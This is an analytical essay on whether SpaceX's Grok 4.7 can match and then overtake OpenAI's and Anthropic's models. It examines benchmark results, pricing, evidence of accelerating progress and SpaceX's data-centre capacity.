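Grok 4.7 was SpaceX's newest model when Musk made his prediction. In SpaceXAI's own launch figures, it was behind Fable 5.1 on four of seven tests and ahead on three. On the harder tests that Artificial Analysis adopted a month later, it was about 20 points behind Astra.

### From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7

Grok 4.5 brought SpaceX close to the leaders again. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 54 points, 16 more than Grok 4.3 from the spring but still six fewer than Fable 5. Six laboratories had a model above 50, up from two in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

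Grok 4.6 closed most of the gap in August. It scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis counted this as a gain of five points over Grok 4.5, not seven. Sol and Fable 5 had also risen by two points since July, so a change in the index probably explains the difference. Grok 4.6 did especially well on agent tasks, tying with Opus 5 for first place at 59 on Artificial Analysis's separate Agentic Index. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) noted that Musk shared this result on X.

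SpaceX didn't stay that close for long:

| Date | Intelligence Index leader | Best Grok | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Fable 5, 60 | Grok 4.5, 54 | 6 |
| 12 August | Claude Opus 5, 63 | Grok 4.6, 61 | 2 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, 66 | Grok 4.6, 61 | 5 |

Two days after Fable 5.1 came out, Astra entered the same version of the index with 61 points, the same score as Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists its running cost as $1.67 per task, twice that of Grok 4.6. On that evidence, SpaceX had matched GPT-6 three weeks before Musk forecast that it would, but Musk evidently disagreed, since on 24 September he described a model of that class as still two to three months away. By then Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, and Astra had moved well ahead of Sol.

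Grok 4.7 was a bigger technical change than its version number suggests. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) described "a new, larger base model" than the one in Grok 4.6, whereas Musk's description in August had sounded like further training of an existing model. SpaceXAI didn't disclose the new model's parameter count, and Artificial Analysis notes that the company hasn't disclosed the size of Grok 4.6 either, so outsiders can't tell how much larger the new base is. Grok 4.7 came out 40 days after Grok 4.6, so SpaceXAI had almost certainly begun pretraining the new base before it released Grok 4.6.

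SpaceXAI also gave Grok 4.7 a longer run of reinforcement learning, with a harder mix of tasks and more weight on problems that take many hours. Training on such problems is slow because a grader can score an attempt only after the model finishes it. SpaceXAI said the resulting model was better at checking its own work and handling long inputs.

The list price stayed at $2 and $6 per million tokens for all three models. A larger model usually costs more to run, so SpaceXAI either found savings elsewhere or accepted a smaller margin on Grok 4.7.

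### The launch table

SpaceXAI published these results with Grok 4.7. The AA-Briefcase figures are ratings, and the rest are percentages.

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Longer coding jobs | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 71.0 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs lasting hours, done by typing commands | 38.0 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
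| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects with many linked tasks | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

The biggest deficit is on Terminal-Bench, where Grok 4.7 finished 38.0% of the jobs and Fable 5.1 finished 57.9%. A gap that wide can come from a fairly small difference in reliability, because one mistake can ruin a job with many steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps and all of them must go right. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54% of such jobs, and a model that manages 95% finishes 36%:

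0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

In real jobs, unlike in this example, a model can often notice a mistake and fix it. But the example shows why SpaceXAI would focus on long tasks and self-checking. Grok's score on Terminal-Bench nearly doubled between versions 4.6 and 4.7, the largest relative gain in the table.

Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 by 7.6 points and Sol by almost 25 in electrical engineering. Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI had trained partly on engineering data, was already well ahead of Sol in that field.

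Grok's lead in legal work is harder to interpret. Its score was almost three times Fable 5.1's, but it failed four tasks out of five. Cross (2026) calculated in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* that a team should expect to run the model about five times for each success. That holds only if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If Grok can do a fifth of the tasks reliably and the rest not at all, running it again would not help. By the same calculation, Fable 5.1 would need about 15 runs per success, so Grok's need for repeated runs is no reason to prefer Fable.

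Grok trailed Fable 5.1 by only 21 rating points on AA-Briefcase, a test in which Artificial Analysis gives each model thousands of source files to work from. That gap would account for less than a fifth of a point on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. So on long office work, Grok was already roughly level with Fable 5.1, one of the two models Musk named.

### What SpaceXAI left out

The table has no column for Astra, although OpenAI had released it more than two weeks earlier. SpaceXAI used Sol, a July model, instead. This makes Grok look better, since Astra was six points ahead of Sol on Artificial Analysis's September index. Epoch AI's index gave a similar order, with Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162.

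The omission matters less than it seems for the coding rows, because the table includes Fable 5.1, Grok's strongest rival in coding. Lee broke down Epoch AI's results by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Astra was strongest in mathematics, where it set a record of 170, but SpaceXAI's table has no mathematics test.

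SpaceXAI did compare Grok with Astra in some separate charts, including one for GDPval, a set of tasks from the work of lawyers, nurses, financial analysts and other professionals. Fable 5.1 had a rating of 1,735, Grok 4.7 had 1,695 and Astra had 1,542. If these ratings work like Arena's, judges would prefer Grok's work to Astra's about 71% of the time. These ratings are SpaceX's best evidence that it had already caught up with GPT-6 in some kinds of work.

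On GDPval, however, Astra scored about 80 rating points below Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used the company's own adaptation of the test. The result still matters to customers who want professional documents, but it is weaker evidence of Astra's general level.

SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.7 at "xhigh", its highest reasoning setting, on every test in the table except DeepSWE, but ran Grok 4.6 only at "high". Some of the apparent progress between the two versions therefore comes from the newer model's longer reasoning. The comparison with Fable 5.1 and Sol is fairer in this respect, because SpaceXAI ran both at their maximum settings.

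CursorBench may favor Grok. Cursor, which makes the test, had belonged to SpaceX for five weeks by the launch and had helped train Grok 4.5. The test's tasks may resemble SpaceXAI's training data, which would raise Grok's score more than its ability to work on other people's code. Fable 5.1 still won by 5.5 points, so the result doesn't look rigged, but the true gap in coding could be wider, as it is on Terminal-Bench.

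Musk ranked Grok 4.7 third in agentic coding. By then Artificial Analysis (2026) showed Astra and Fable 5.1 sharing the lead in its Coding Agent Index, so third was the highest place he could give Grok without claiming it beat either of them. Even third place was ambitious, because in early September Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had both roughly equalled Astra on that index.

### A wider gap on harder tests

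SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.6 with its Intelligence Index score but didn't cite the index when it launched Grok 4.7. The most useful comparison comes from version 5 of the index. Grok 4.7 and Astra were both on sale when Musk wrote, so their results on this later test still give some indication of the gap in September.

On version 5, Grok 4.7 was about 20 points behind Astra. Grok 4.6, which scored 31, was 26 points behind, although it had been level with Astra eight weeks earlier.

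By version 5, Artificial Analysis had dropped five of the nine benchmarks in its early September index and replaced the other four with newer versions. The dropped benchmarks included GDPval, on which Grok did well and Astra did poorly, and the science test that had become too easy. The new tests include more long tasks, and Grok 4.6 had finished only 20.3% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The difference probably existed already, but the earlier index was too easy to show it.

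The difficulty and length of the new tasks seem a better explanation than Grok having learned from material resembling the older, public tests. Artificial Analysis now draws 60% of the index from tests with private questions or answers, which would remove any advantage from such material. But Grok 4.6 had come within two points of Astra on AutomationBench-AA, which also uses private tasks, and it should have done badly there if its earlier scores had depended mainly on familiar questions. The published scores can't rule out that both explanations are partly right.

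SpaceX could also object to the way Artificial Analysis runs the tests. A model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and passes it the results, and models often do better in one they were trained with. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis uses a minimal harness that favours no company, according to a post reproduced by The Code. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to work with its own Grok Bot harness, and many customers use Grok inside Cursor. Grok may therefore do somewhat better in practice than on the index, but the difference in harness is unlikely to account for 20 points.

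Grok did better than Astra on one part of the index. Its hallucination rate was 29%, down from 34% for Grok 4.6, compared with 51% for Astra. Cross took Grok's figure to mean that the model produces false information nearly one time in three, which is too harsh, because the rate leaves out the questions that the model gets right. Grok 4.7 answered 47% correctly, so it gave a wrong answer to about 15% of all the questions:

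(1 − 0.47) × 0.29 ≈ 0.15

For the rest, Grok mostly responded with some form of "I don't know." A customer who needed a model to look up facts unsupervised might reasonably have preferred it to Astra.

The gap is harder to express in months. Grok 4.7 beat Sol on five of the seven tests in SpaceXAI's table, about ten weeks after OpenAI released Sol. By that measure, SpaceX was two to three months behind OpenAI, which is close to the delay in Musk's forecast that it would match GPT-6. But two of the tests come from companies or fields where Grok had an obvious advantage, and its lead over Sol on Terminal-Bench was less than one point. The version 5 scores suggest that SpaceX was more than ten weeks behind.

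### Was Grok ahead on price and speed?

SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models." List prices support the price claim. OpenAI had cut Sol to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so Grok cost half as much for input and less than a third as much for output. Grok cost a fifth as much as Fable 5.1 or Astra for input and about an eighth as much for output.

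Grok's cost per finished task was less impressive. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) cited measurements from Artificial Analysis of about $3.74 per task at Grok's highest setting. Anthropic's best model, Fable 5.1, cost about twice as much on the September index, at $7.63, but Astra cost less than Grok, at $3.26. Grok 4.7's default setting was cheaper than Astra, at about $2.73 per task, but its results were somewhat worse than at the highest setting.

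Grok lost its price advantage over Astra by using many more tokens. Cross reported averages of 81,000 output tokens per task for Grok 4.7 at its highest setting, 36,000 for Grok 4.6 at "high" and 27,000 for Astra. Even so, Grok's output was cheaper:

Grok 4.7: 81,000 × $6 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.49

Astra: 27,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $1.35

Most of Grok's bill must therefore have come from reading. An agent works in steps, and at each step it usually has to reread the record of its work so far. On version 5, Grok 4.6 read about 57 tokens for every one it wrote, according to figures in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. Companies charge less for text that the model has just processed, but the discount is smaller for Grok. Such text costs $0.50 per million tokens with Grok and $1 with Astra, so Grok's five-to-one advantage in list price falls to two to one. SpaceXAI also doubles all its rates when a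 request contains more than 200,000 tokens, which a long job can easily exceed.

The cost of running Grok had been rising since July, although its token prices hadn't changed. The average cost per task rose from $0.31 with Grok 4.5 to $0.84 with Grok 4.6. On the later index, Grok 4.7 cost twice as much as Grok 4.6 at the settings SpaceXAI chose for its launch table, and 47% more when both ran at the default. Part of Grok's improvement came from longer answers and longer working sessions. This is a sensible way to improve a model whose tokens are cheap, but it reduces its price advantage.

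The claim about speed has the same weakness. SpaceXAI serves Grok 4.7 at the same speed as Grok 4.6, which Artificial Analysis measured at 78 tokens per second. At that rate, Grok 4.7 needs about 17 minutes to write 81,000 tokens, and Grok 4.6 needs less than eight to write 36,000. Artificial Analysis had already rated Grok 4.6 at its highest setting as slower than average, at 12.5 minutes per task.

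SpaceXAI also offers a fast variant of Grok 4.7 that produces output twice as fast at twice the price. Digital Matters noted that customers can get it only through Cursor and SpaceXAI's own coding tool, Grok Build. At double the token rates, the average task would cost about $7.48, almost as much as with Fable 5.1.

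## Can faster improvement close the gap in six months?

Musk said that SpaceX would take first place if its second derivative stayed strong. For benchmark scores, the first derivative is the rate of improvement, here the number of points a company gains in a year. The second derivative is how quickly that rate is changing.

### Musk's condition as a formula

Suppose SpaceX and a rival both accelerate steadily. After a time *t*, the rival's lead is:

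gap(t) = g + (r − s)t − ½(b − a)t²

- *g* is the rival's lead at the start.
- *s* is SpaceX's speed at the start, and *r* is the rival's.
- *b* is SpaceX's acceleration, and *a* is the rival's.

The formula includes the ½ because extra speed builds up gradually, so a company has, on average, only half of it over the period. SpaceX takes the lead when the gap falls below zero.

Musk's condition concerns only SpaceX's acceleration, *b*, but the formula contains *b* − *a*, the difference between SpaceX's acceleration and its rival's. If both companies accelerate equally, the last term is zero, and SpaceX can catch up only if it was already improving faster. If the rival accelerates more, SpaceX could keep a strong second derivative for six months and still end up further behind. Musk's prediction that SpaceX will lead therefore also assumes, though he didn't say so, that it will accelerate by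 enough more than OpenAI and Anthropic to overtake them.

The matching claim doesn't depend on this premise. Astra and September's Fable 5.1 are finished models, so *r* and *a* are zero, and SpaceX could match them without accelerating.

### How far away is a fixed target?

SpaceXAI's launch figures for Grok 4.7 make the matching claim look quite reasonable. On CursorBench, Grok rose from 40.4 to 46.3 in the 40 days between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and Fable 5.1 was another 5.5 points ahead. At the same pace, Grok would need:

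5.5 ÷ (5.9 ÷ 40) ≈ 37 days

That gives a date of about 28 October. On Terminal-Bench, where Grok was furthest behind, it had gained 17.7 points and needed 19.9 more, which would take about 45 days at its recent pace. Fable 5.1 was also ahead in clinical reasoning and long office projects, where the same calculation gives 26 days and 8 days. All four dates fall before 24 November, when Musk's two-to-three-month window opens. Even at half its recent pace on Terminal-Bench, SpaceX would catch up a few days before Christmas.

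These dates are probably too early. Part of Grok 4.7's gain came from its higher reasoning setting. If that setting explains a third of the gain on CursorBench, the estimate rises from 37 days to 56. Grok 4.7 also had a new, larger base model, and SpaceX is unlikely to produce a new one every 40 days. The estimate also depends on the release date, and would have been 56 days if Grok 4.7 had launched 20 days later with the same scores.

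Percentages can also mislead. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, because scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as models approach the maximum. On the standard curve of this kind, going from 80% to 90% takes twice as much extra ability as going from 50% to 60%, so a straight-line forecast is too optimistic near the top. Grok's Terminal-Bench scores weren't near the top, and converting them from percentages to ability shortens the wait from 45 days to 37.

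The example's main weakness as support for the leading claim is that two releases give only one rate of improvement. Measuring acceleration requires at least three releases on the same scale.

### Was SpaceX accelerating?

The Epoch Capabilities Index scores older and newer Groks on the same scale. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of reasoning models that set a record on release, and it rises by 14 points a year. The last column below shows how much time passed between the line reaching each Grok's score and that Grok's release.

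| Model | Released | Score | Months behind the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 152.1 | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | 149.2 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | 7.0 |

(Grok 4.20 came before Grok 4.3, despite its number.) SpaceX was catching up over the summer, but from a much worse position than it had held a year earlier.

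Grok improved at a rate of about 21 points a year between April and July, and about 23.5 between July and August. These rates imply an acceleration of roughly 15 points a year, per year, but the result is very sensitive to Grok 4.5's estimated score and to which model the calculation starts from. Epoch AI's margin of error for Grok 4.5 runs from 152.4 to 155.9. If its true score was one point higher than the estimate, the two rates become 26 and 13, which would mean SpaceX was slowing down. If the calculation starts from Grok 4.20 instead of the weaker Grok 4.3 Beta, the earlier rate is only 5, and the acceleration appears much larger.

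Acceleration is hard to measure, even with several years of results from the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier results, checked how well it predicted later ones, then added another result and repeated the test. Three measures showed clear acceleration, but several curves predicted about equally well, so the researchers couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

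Two straight lines gave the best description overall, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress became two to three times faster when companies adopted reasoning, then stayed at a fairly constant speed. SpaceX's recovery may follow the same pattern. Data from Cursor and a larger base model could have made its progress faster, and it might well keep that new speed. Its second derivative would then fall back to about zero, and Musk's condition would fail even though SpaceX was still improving quickly.

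### The same sum with a moving rival

Grok is further behind even the fixed targets on this index. Epoch AI put Fable 5.1 at 164 and Astra at 166. If Grok gained 23.5 points a year from 12 August, it would match Fable 5.1 around 12 December and Astra around 12 January, so the matching claim would succeed for Fable 5.1 and narrowly fail for Astra. These dates are uncertain by several weeks, since an error of one point shifts them by about 16 days.

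To lead, SpaceX has to catch a frontier that keeps moving. On 12 August Epoch AI's line stood at 164.4, which was 8.3 points above Grok 4.6. If neither side accelerates, SpaceX closes the gap in:

8.3 ÷ (23.5 − 14) ≈ 0.87 years

That is late June 2027, about three months after Musk's deadline. SpaceX would therefore have to improve faster to lead by March, as Musk predicted, but how much faster depends on what its rivals do.

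### Are OpenAI and Anthropic accelerating too?

There is good evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

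The estimate comes partly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on that scale since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

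Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR has some independence. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, without any lasting change of speed. He wrote that the public models alone would fit that explanation. A user of the forum LessWrong found in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a jump with Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well.

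Astra's score slightly supports the doubters. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, was at 165.3 on the day Astra came out, and Astra scored 166. So in September, released models were still improving at roughly the old pace. If the contest in March is between models on sale, SpaceX benefits from any delay before its rivals' internal progress reaches customers.

The evidence about OpenAI comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tests this on a fixed sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the results for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood. METR staff Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) then fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They estimated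 that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The speed-up may not last. A LessWrong user argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In Musk's terms, that would be a burst of speed without a lasting second derivative. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a permanent sevenfold speed-up, especially since the steep part of the trend covers less than a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) added that OpenAI's sample of code is small and that a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

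Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gave their capability scores as 127 and 149. The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in combined capability indexes such as Epoch AI's. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. OpenAI's pretraining has clearly sped up, but that is no reason to expect its products to improve seven times as fast.

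The table below uses the formula to project each possibility to 24 March 2027. Every row starts on 12 August, with SpaceX 8.3 points behind and improving at 23.5 points a year.

| SpaceX's acceleration | Frontier's speed | Frontier's acceleration | Result on 24 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | SpaceX 2.5 points behind |
| 15 | 14 | 0 | SpaceX 0.3 points ahead |
| 15 | 14 | 15 | SpaceX 2.5 points behind |
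| 15 | 20 | 0 | SpaceX 3.3 points behind |
| 15 | 28 | 0 | SpaceX 8.2 points behind |

If SpaceX accelerates as much as Grok's summer scores suggest and the frontier keeps its old pace, Musk's forecast is almost exactly right. It fails if rivals accelerate as much as SpaceX does. It also fails if the frontier is already moving 1.4 times or twice as fast as Epoch AI's trend line of 14 points a year, as METR's two estimates would suggest. Twice is probably too high, because the trend line already includes some of Anthropic's faster progress, but even at 1.4 times, SpaceX would be more than three points short.

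### What happens when AI speeds up AI research

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI's help with research. If so, the leaders' advantage grows as they pull further ahead, because better models help them build the next ones sooner.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes a model's capability to the computing power used to train it and to better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. She calculates that if computing power keeps growing only at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.

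Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, both matter equally:

speed of finding improvements ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Algorithmic progress speeds up only with the square root of labour if experiments get no extra chips, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need still more help to keep up that speed. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic staff informally estimate about twelve times.

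The square root also limits how much the leaders gain from having better AI. Suppose Anthropic's models multiply its researchers' work by ten and SpaceX's models multiply theirs by five. With equal numbers of researchers and chips, Anthropic would find improvements only about 1.4 times as fast as SpaceX, since √(10 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.4. SpaceX could cancel that advantage by using twice as much computing power as Anthropic for its experiments, so Musk's boast about hardware is somewhat relevant.

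If the whole field speeds up, the same delay produces a larger gap in scores. A company that stays exactly seven months behind a frontier improving by 14 points a year trails by about 8 points. If the frontier's pace doubles to 28 points a year, the same seven months amount to about 16 points. SpaceX could therefore repeat its rivals' progress at the same speed, seven months later, and the gap would still double.

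Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of Musk's six months, including the March deadline, falls within that year.

### What followers can copy

A company that is behind has some advantages of its own. It knows what is possible, and it can skip many of the leaders' failed experiments. The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about five weeks after the full version of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI described R1 as matching o1's performance at what was presumably a fraction of the development cost. It also estimated that better techniques and data make a model of given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate, a company that waits six months pays about 58% of the original cost:

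1 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.58

This supports the matching claim. Astra will be nearly four months old on 24 December, and SpaceX should be able to build something similar for less than OpenAI spent.

Copying is much less useful for taking the lead than for catching up, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If copying halved the gap every four months, an eight-point gap would shrink to four points, then two, then one, but SpaceX would never get ahead. To overtake its rivals, it has to find improvements that they haven't found. R1 didn't quite catch up with o1 on the Epoch index, where it is three points lower.

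The leader's margin on the Intelligence Index shrank from four points to one between early June and mid-July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5 stayed first throughout, and Anthropic then extended its lead with Fable 5.1. Epoch AI lists 23 models that have set a record since March 2023, 10 among ordinary models and 13 among reasoning models. All of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Grok 4, from Musk's company, was only 0.6 points below the record when it came out in July 2025.

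The leaders also try to make copying harder. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A follower can buy access to a rival's finished model and study what it does, but that doesn't reveal how the rival trained it.

Leaders usually also have more customers, and so more money to spend on the next model. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. This advantage matters less against SpaceX than against most followers, because SpaceX can pay for AI with Starlink's income and the money from its share sale.

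### Does it help that SpaceX started later?

Musk compared SpaceX's three years of work on AI with Anthropic's six and OpenAI's ten, and these figures are about right. He implied that a company that has come almost as far in much less time must be improving faster and will soon lead.

Much of that speed came from starting late. OpenAI took seven years to release ChatGPT. By the time Musk founded xAI, the basic method for building such a chatbot was widely known, and he could hire people who had used it. xAI released its first Grok within eight months. A latecomer gets this advantage only once, so its early speed is weak evidence of whether it will improve faster than its rivals after catching up.

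The average since a company's founding can also hide a recent slowdown. From Grok 4 in July 2025 to Grok 4.6 in August 2026, Musk's models gained 9.2 points on the Epoch index, or about 8.5 points a year, while the frontier gained 14 points a year. His company fell further behind for most of its third year, and the case for acceleration depends on the few months since April.

Musk has a point that a company's age doesn't determine its rank. Anthropic is more than five years younger than OpenAI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reported that by early 2026 insiders nearly agreed Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, though it still described the race as too close to call. But Anthropic took about five years to get there, and its founders had already built leading models at OpenAI.

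In May Musk cited SpaceX's history as a reason for patience. IBTimes UK quoted him as saying that the rocket company had achieved nothing of note after three years, and that people wrote it off after six, when it had had three launch failures in a row. Its later success shows that a company can recover from a slow start, but many never do. The comparison is also a poor fit for his September timetable, because his AI company will be only four years old in March 2027, and at that age the rocket company still had years of trouble ahead.

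## Is computing power the obstacle?

Musk's closing remark that hardware is hard was a reason to expect SpaceX to win, since he thinks the company is exceptionally good at it. But seven weeks earlier, on SpaceX's first earnings call since its stock market listing, he had called data centres on the ground "a trivial problem" compared with giant reusable rockets (SpaceX, 2026). He also likened SpaceX's engineers to the New York Yankees playing a children's team. Sataua (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* that the competitors he compared to children include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have long dominated the business.

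Musk's remark covers both building data centers and using them to train models. SpaceX is very fast at constructing buildings and installing power and chips, but it has a mixed record of getting the chips to train a model together.

### What it takes to bring a data centre online

Musk has saved time on data centres by converting existing buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) report in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that his company built the 300-megawatt Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days. It then built 200 megawatts at Colossus 2, also in the Memphis area, in six months. The first building it constructed from scratch, nicknamed MiniHard, was on course to reach 450 to 500 megawatts about five months after the walls started going up.

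Getting power for a data center often takes longer than constructing the building. A utility can take years to connect a customer that wants hundreds of megawatts, so SpaceX generates its own electricity with gas turbines. It put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to avoid permit delays. Between February and July 2026, the plant grew from 27 turbines to 69, and its capacity rose from about 0.5 gigawatts to more than 1.2.

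Training also makes the demand for power swing, because thousands of chips calculate and then wait at the same time. Batteries can smooth out these swings. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, reported that SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, enough to supply 1.2 gigawatts for almost five hours. They also reported that Musk was trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to quiet complaints about noise and partly to house construction workers.

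Almost all the electricity that computing equipment uses turns into heat. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate that the Memphis campus has about 670,000 AI chips and 1.29 gigawatts of computing equipment, which works out at 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia sells its newest chips in racks of 72. At that average, one rack gives off as much heat as about 70 electric room heaters, and the data centre has to remove it day and night.

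The chips themselves are scarce. In August Musk said that the industry's main shortage was memory, with output growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. By October he was instead naming power, cooling and other infrastructure as the bottleneck, according to 东方财富网's *算力狂飙、星舰高飞！SpaceX财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of that month's earnings call. Musk's engineers install chips quickly once they arrive. Tom's Hardware reported that they set up their first 100,000 in 19 days, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says usually takes four years.

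### Why is it hard to make the chips work as one?

In a training run, engineers divide each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates corrections to the model's parameters from its own share. The chips then exchange results so they all continue from the same updated model. They do this many thousands of times, and each round takes as long as the slowest chip. If half the chips need one second for their share and the other half need two, the fast ones spend half their time waiting. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but the right balance is hard to find.

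Distance also slows the exchange. A signal in optical fibre takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles, compared with half a microsecond across a 100-metre hall. The chips send so many messages in every round that the delays add up.

Failures become routine at this scale too. Suppose a chip breaks down once in five years on average. That is excellent for a single chip, but in a cluster of 100,000 one will fail about every 26 minutes:

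5 × 365 × 24 × 60 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 26

Engineers save copies of the model at intervals during training and restart from the latest copy when something breaks. Engineers who handle this badly can lose a good part of a cluster's working time.

SpaceX ran into several of these problems at Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, writes that the company struggled with delays when it tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Colossus 1 also had an ageing network and mixed generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX's newer sites use a single generation, which should remove one of these problems.

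Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) attributed it to weak demand instead, and reported that Grok was using only 11% of the site's computing power. The two explanations are compatible, because too few people were using Grok to fill the chips with everyday requests and the site was also awkward to use for training. The data centre, which Musk's company built in record time, did much less for Grok than its size suggested.

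### How much compute does SpaceX have?

SpaceX counts its capacity in gigawatts of nameplate compute, which means the power its equipment is designed to draw.

| Date | Capacity in gigawatts |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 |
| March 2026 | 1.0 |
| June 2026 | 1.4 |
| October 2026 | 1.7 |
| End of 2026, planned | 2.5 to 3 |
| End of 2027, planned | about 13 |

Epoch AI's estimate for Memphis is close enough to the company's figures to make them credible. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) gives a higher count, well above a million chips at the two Colossus sites in May, which is hard to believe. At the average power draw per chip in Epoch AI's estimate, a million chips would need about 1.9 gigawatts, more than SpaceX had even in October.

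Musk keeps expanding his plans for computing power. In August he expected a total nearer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. In October he was fairly confident of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 alone, on top of the 2.5 to 3 due by the end of 2026.

SpaceX has the sites for much of this. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts of capacity under construction in early November and identified more than 9 gigawatts in total. They think 13 gigawatts is possible, and they were right to take SpaceX's building speed seriously when many others did not.

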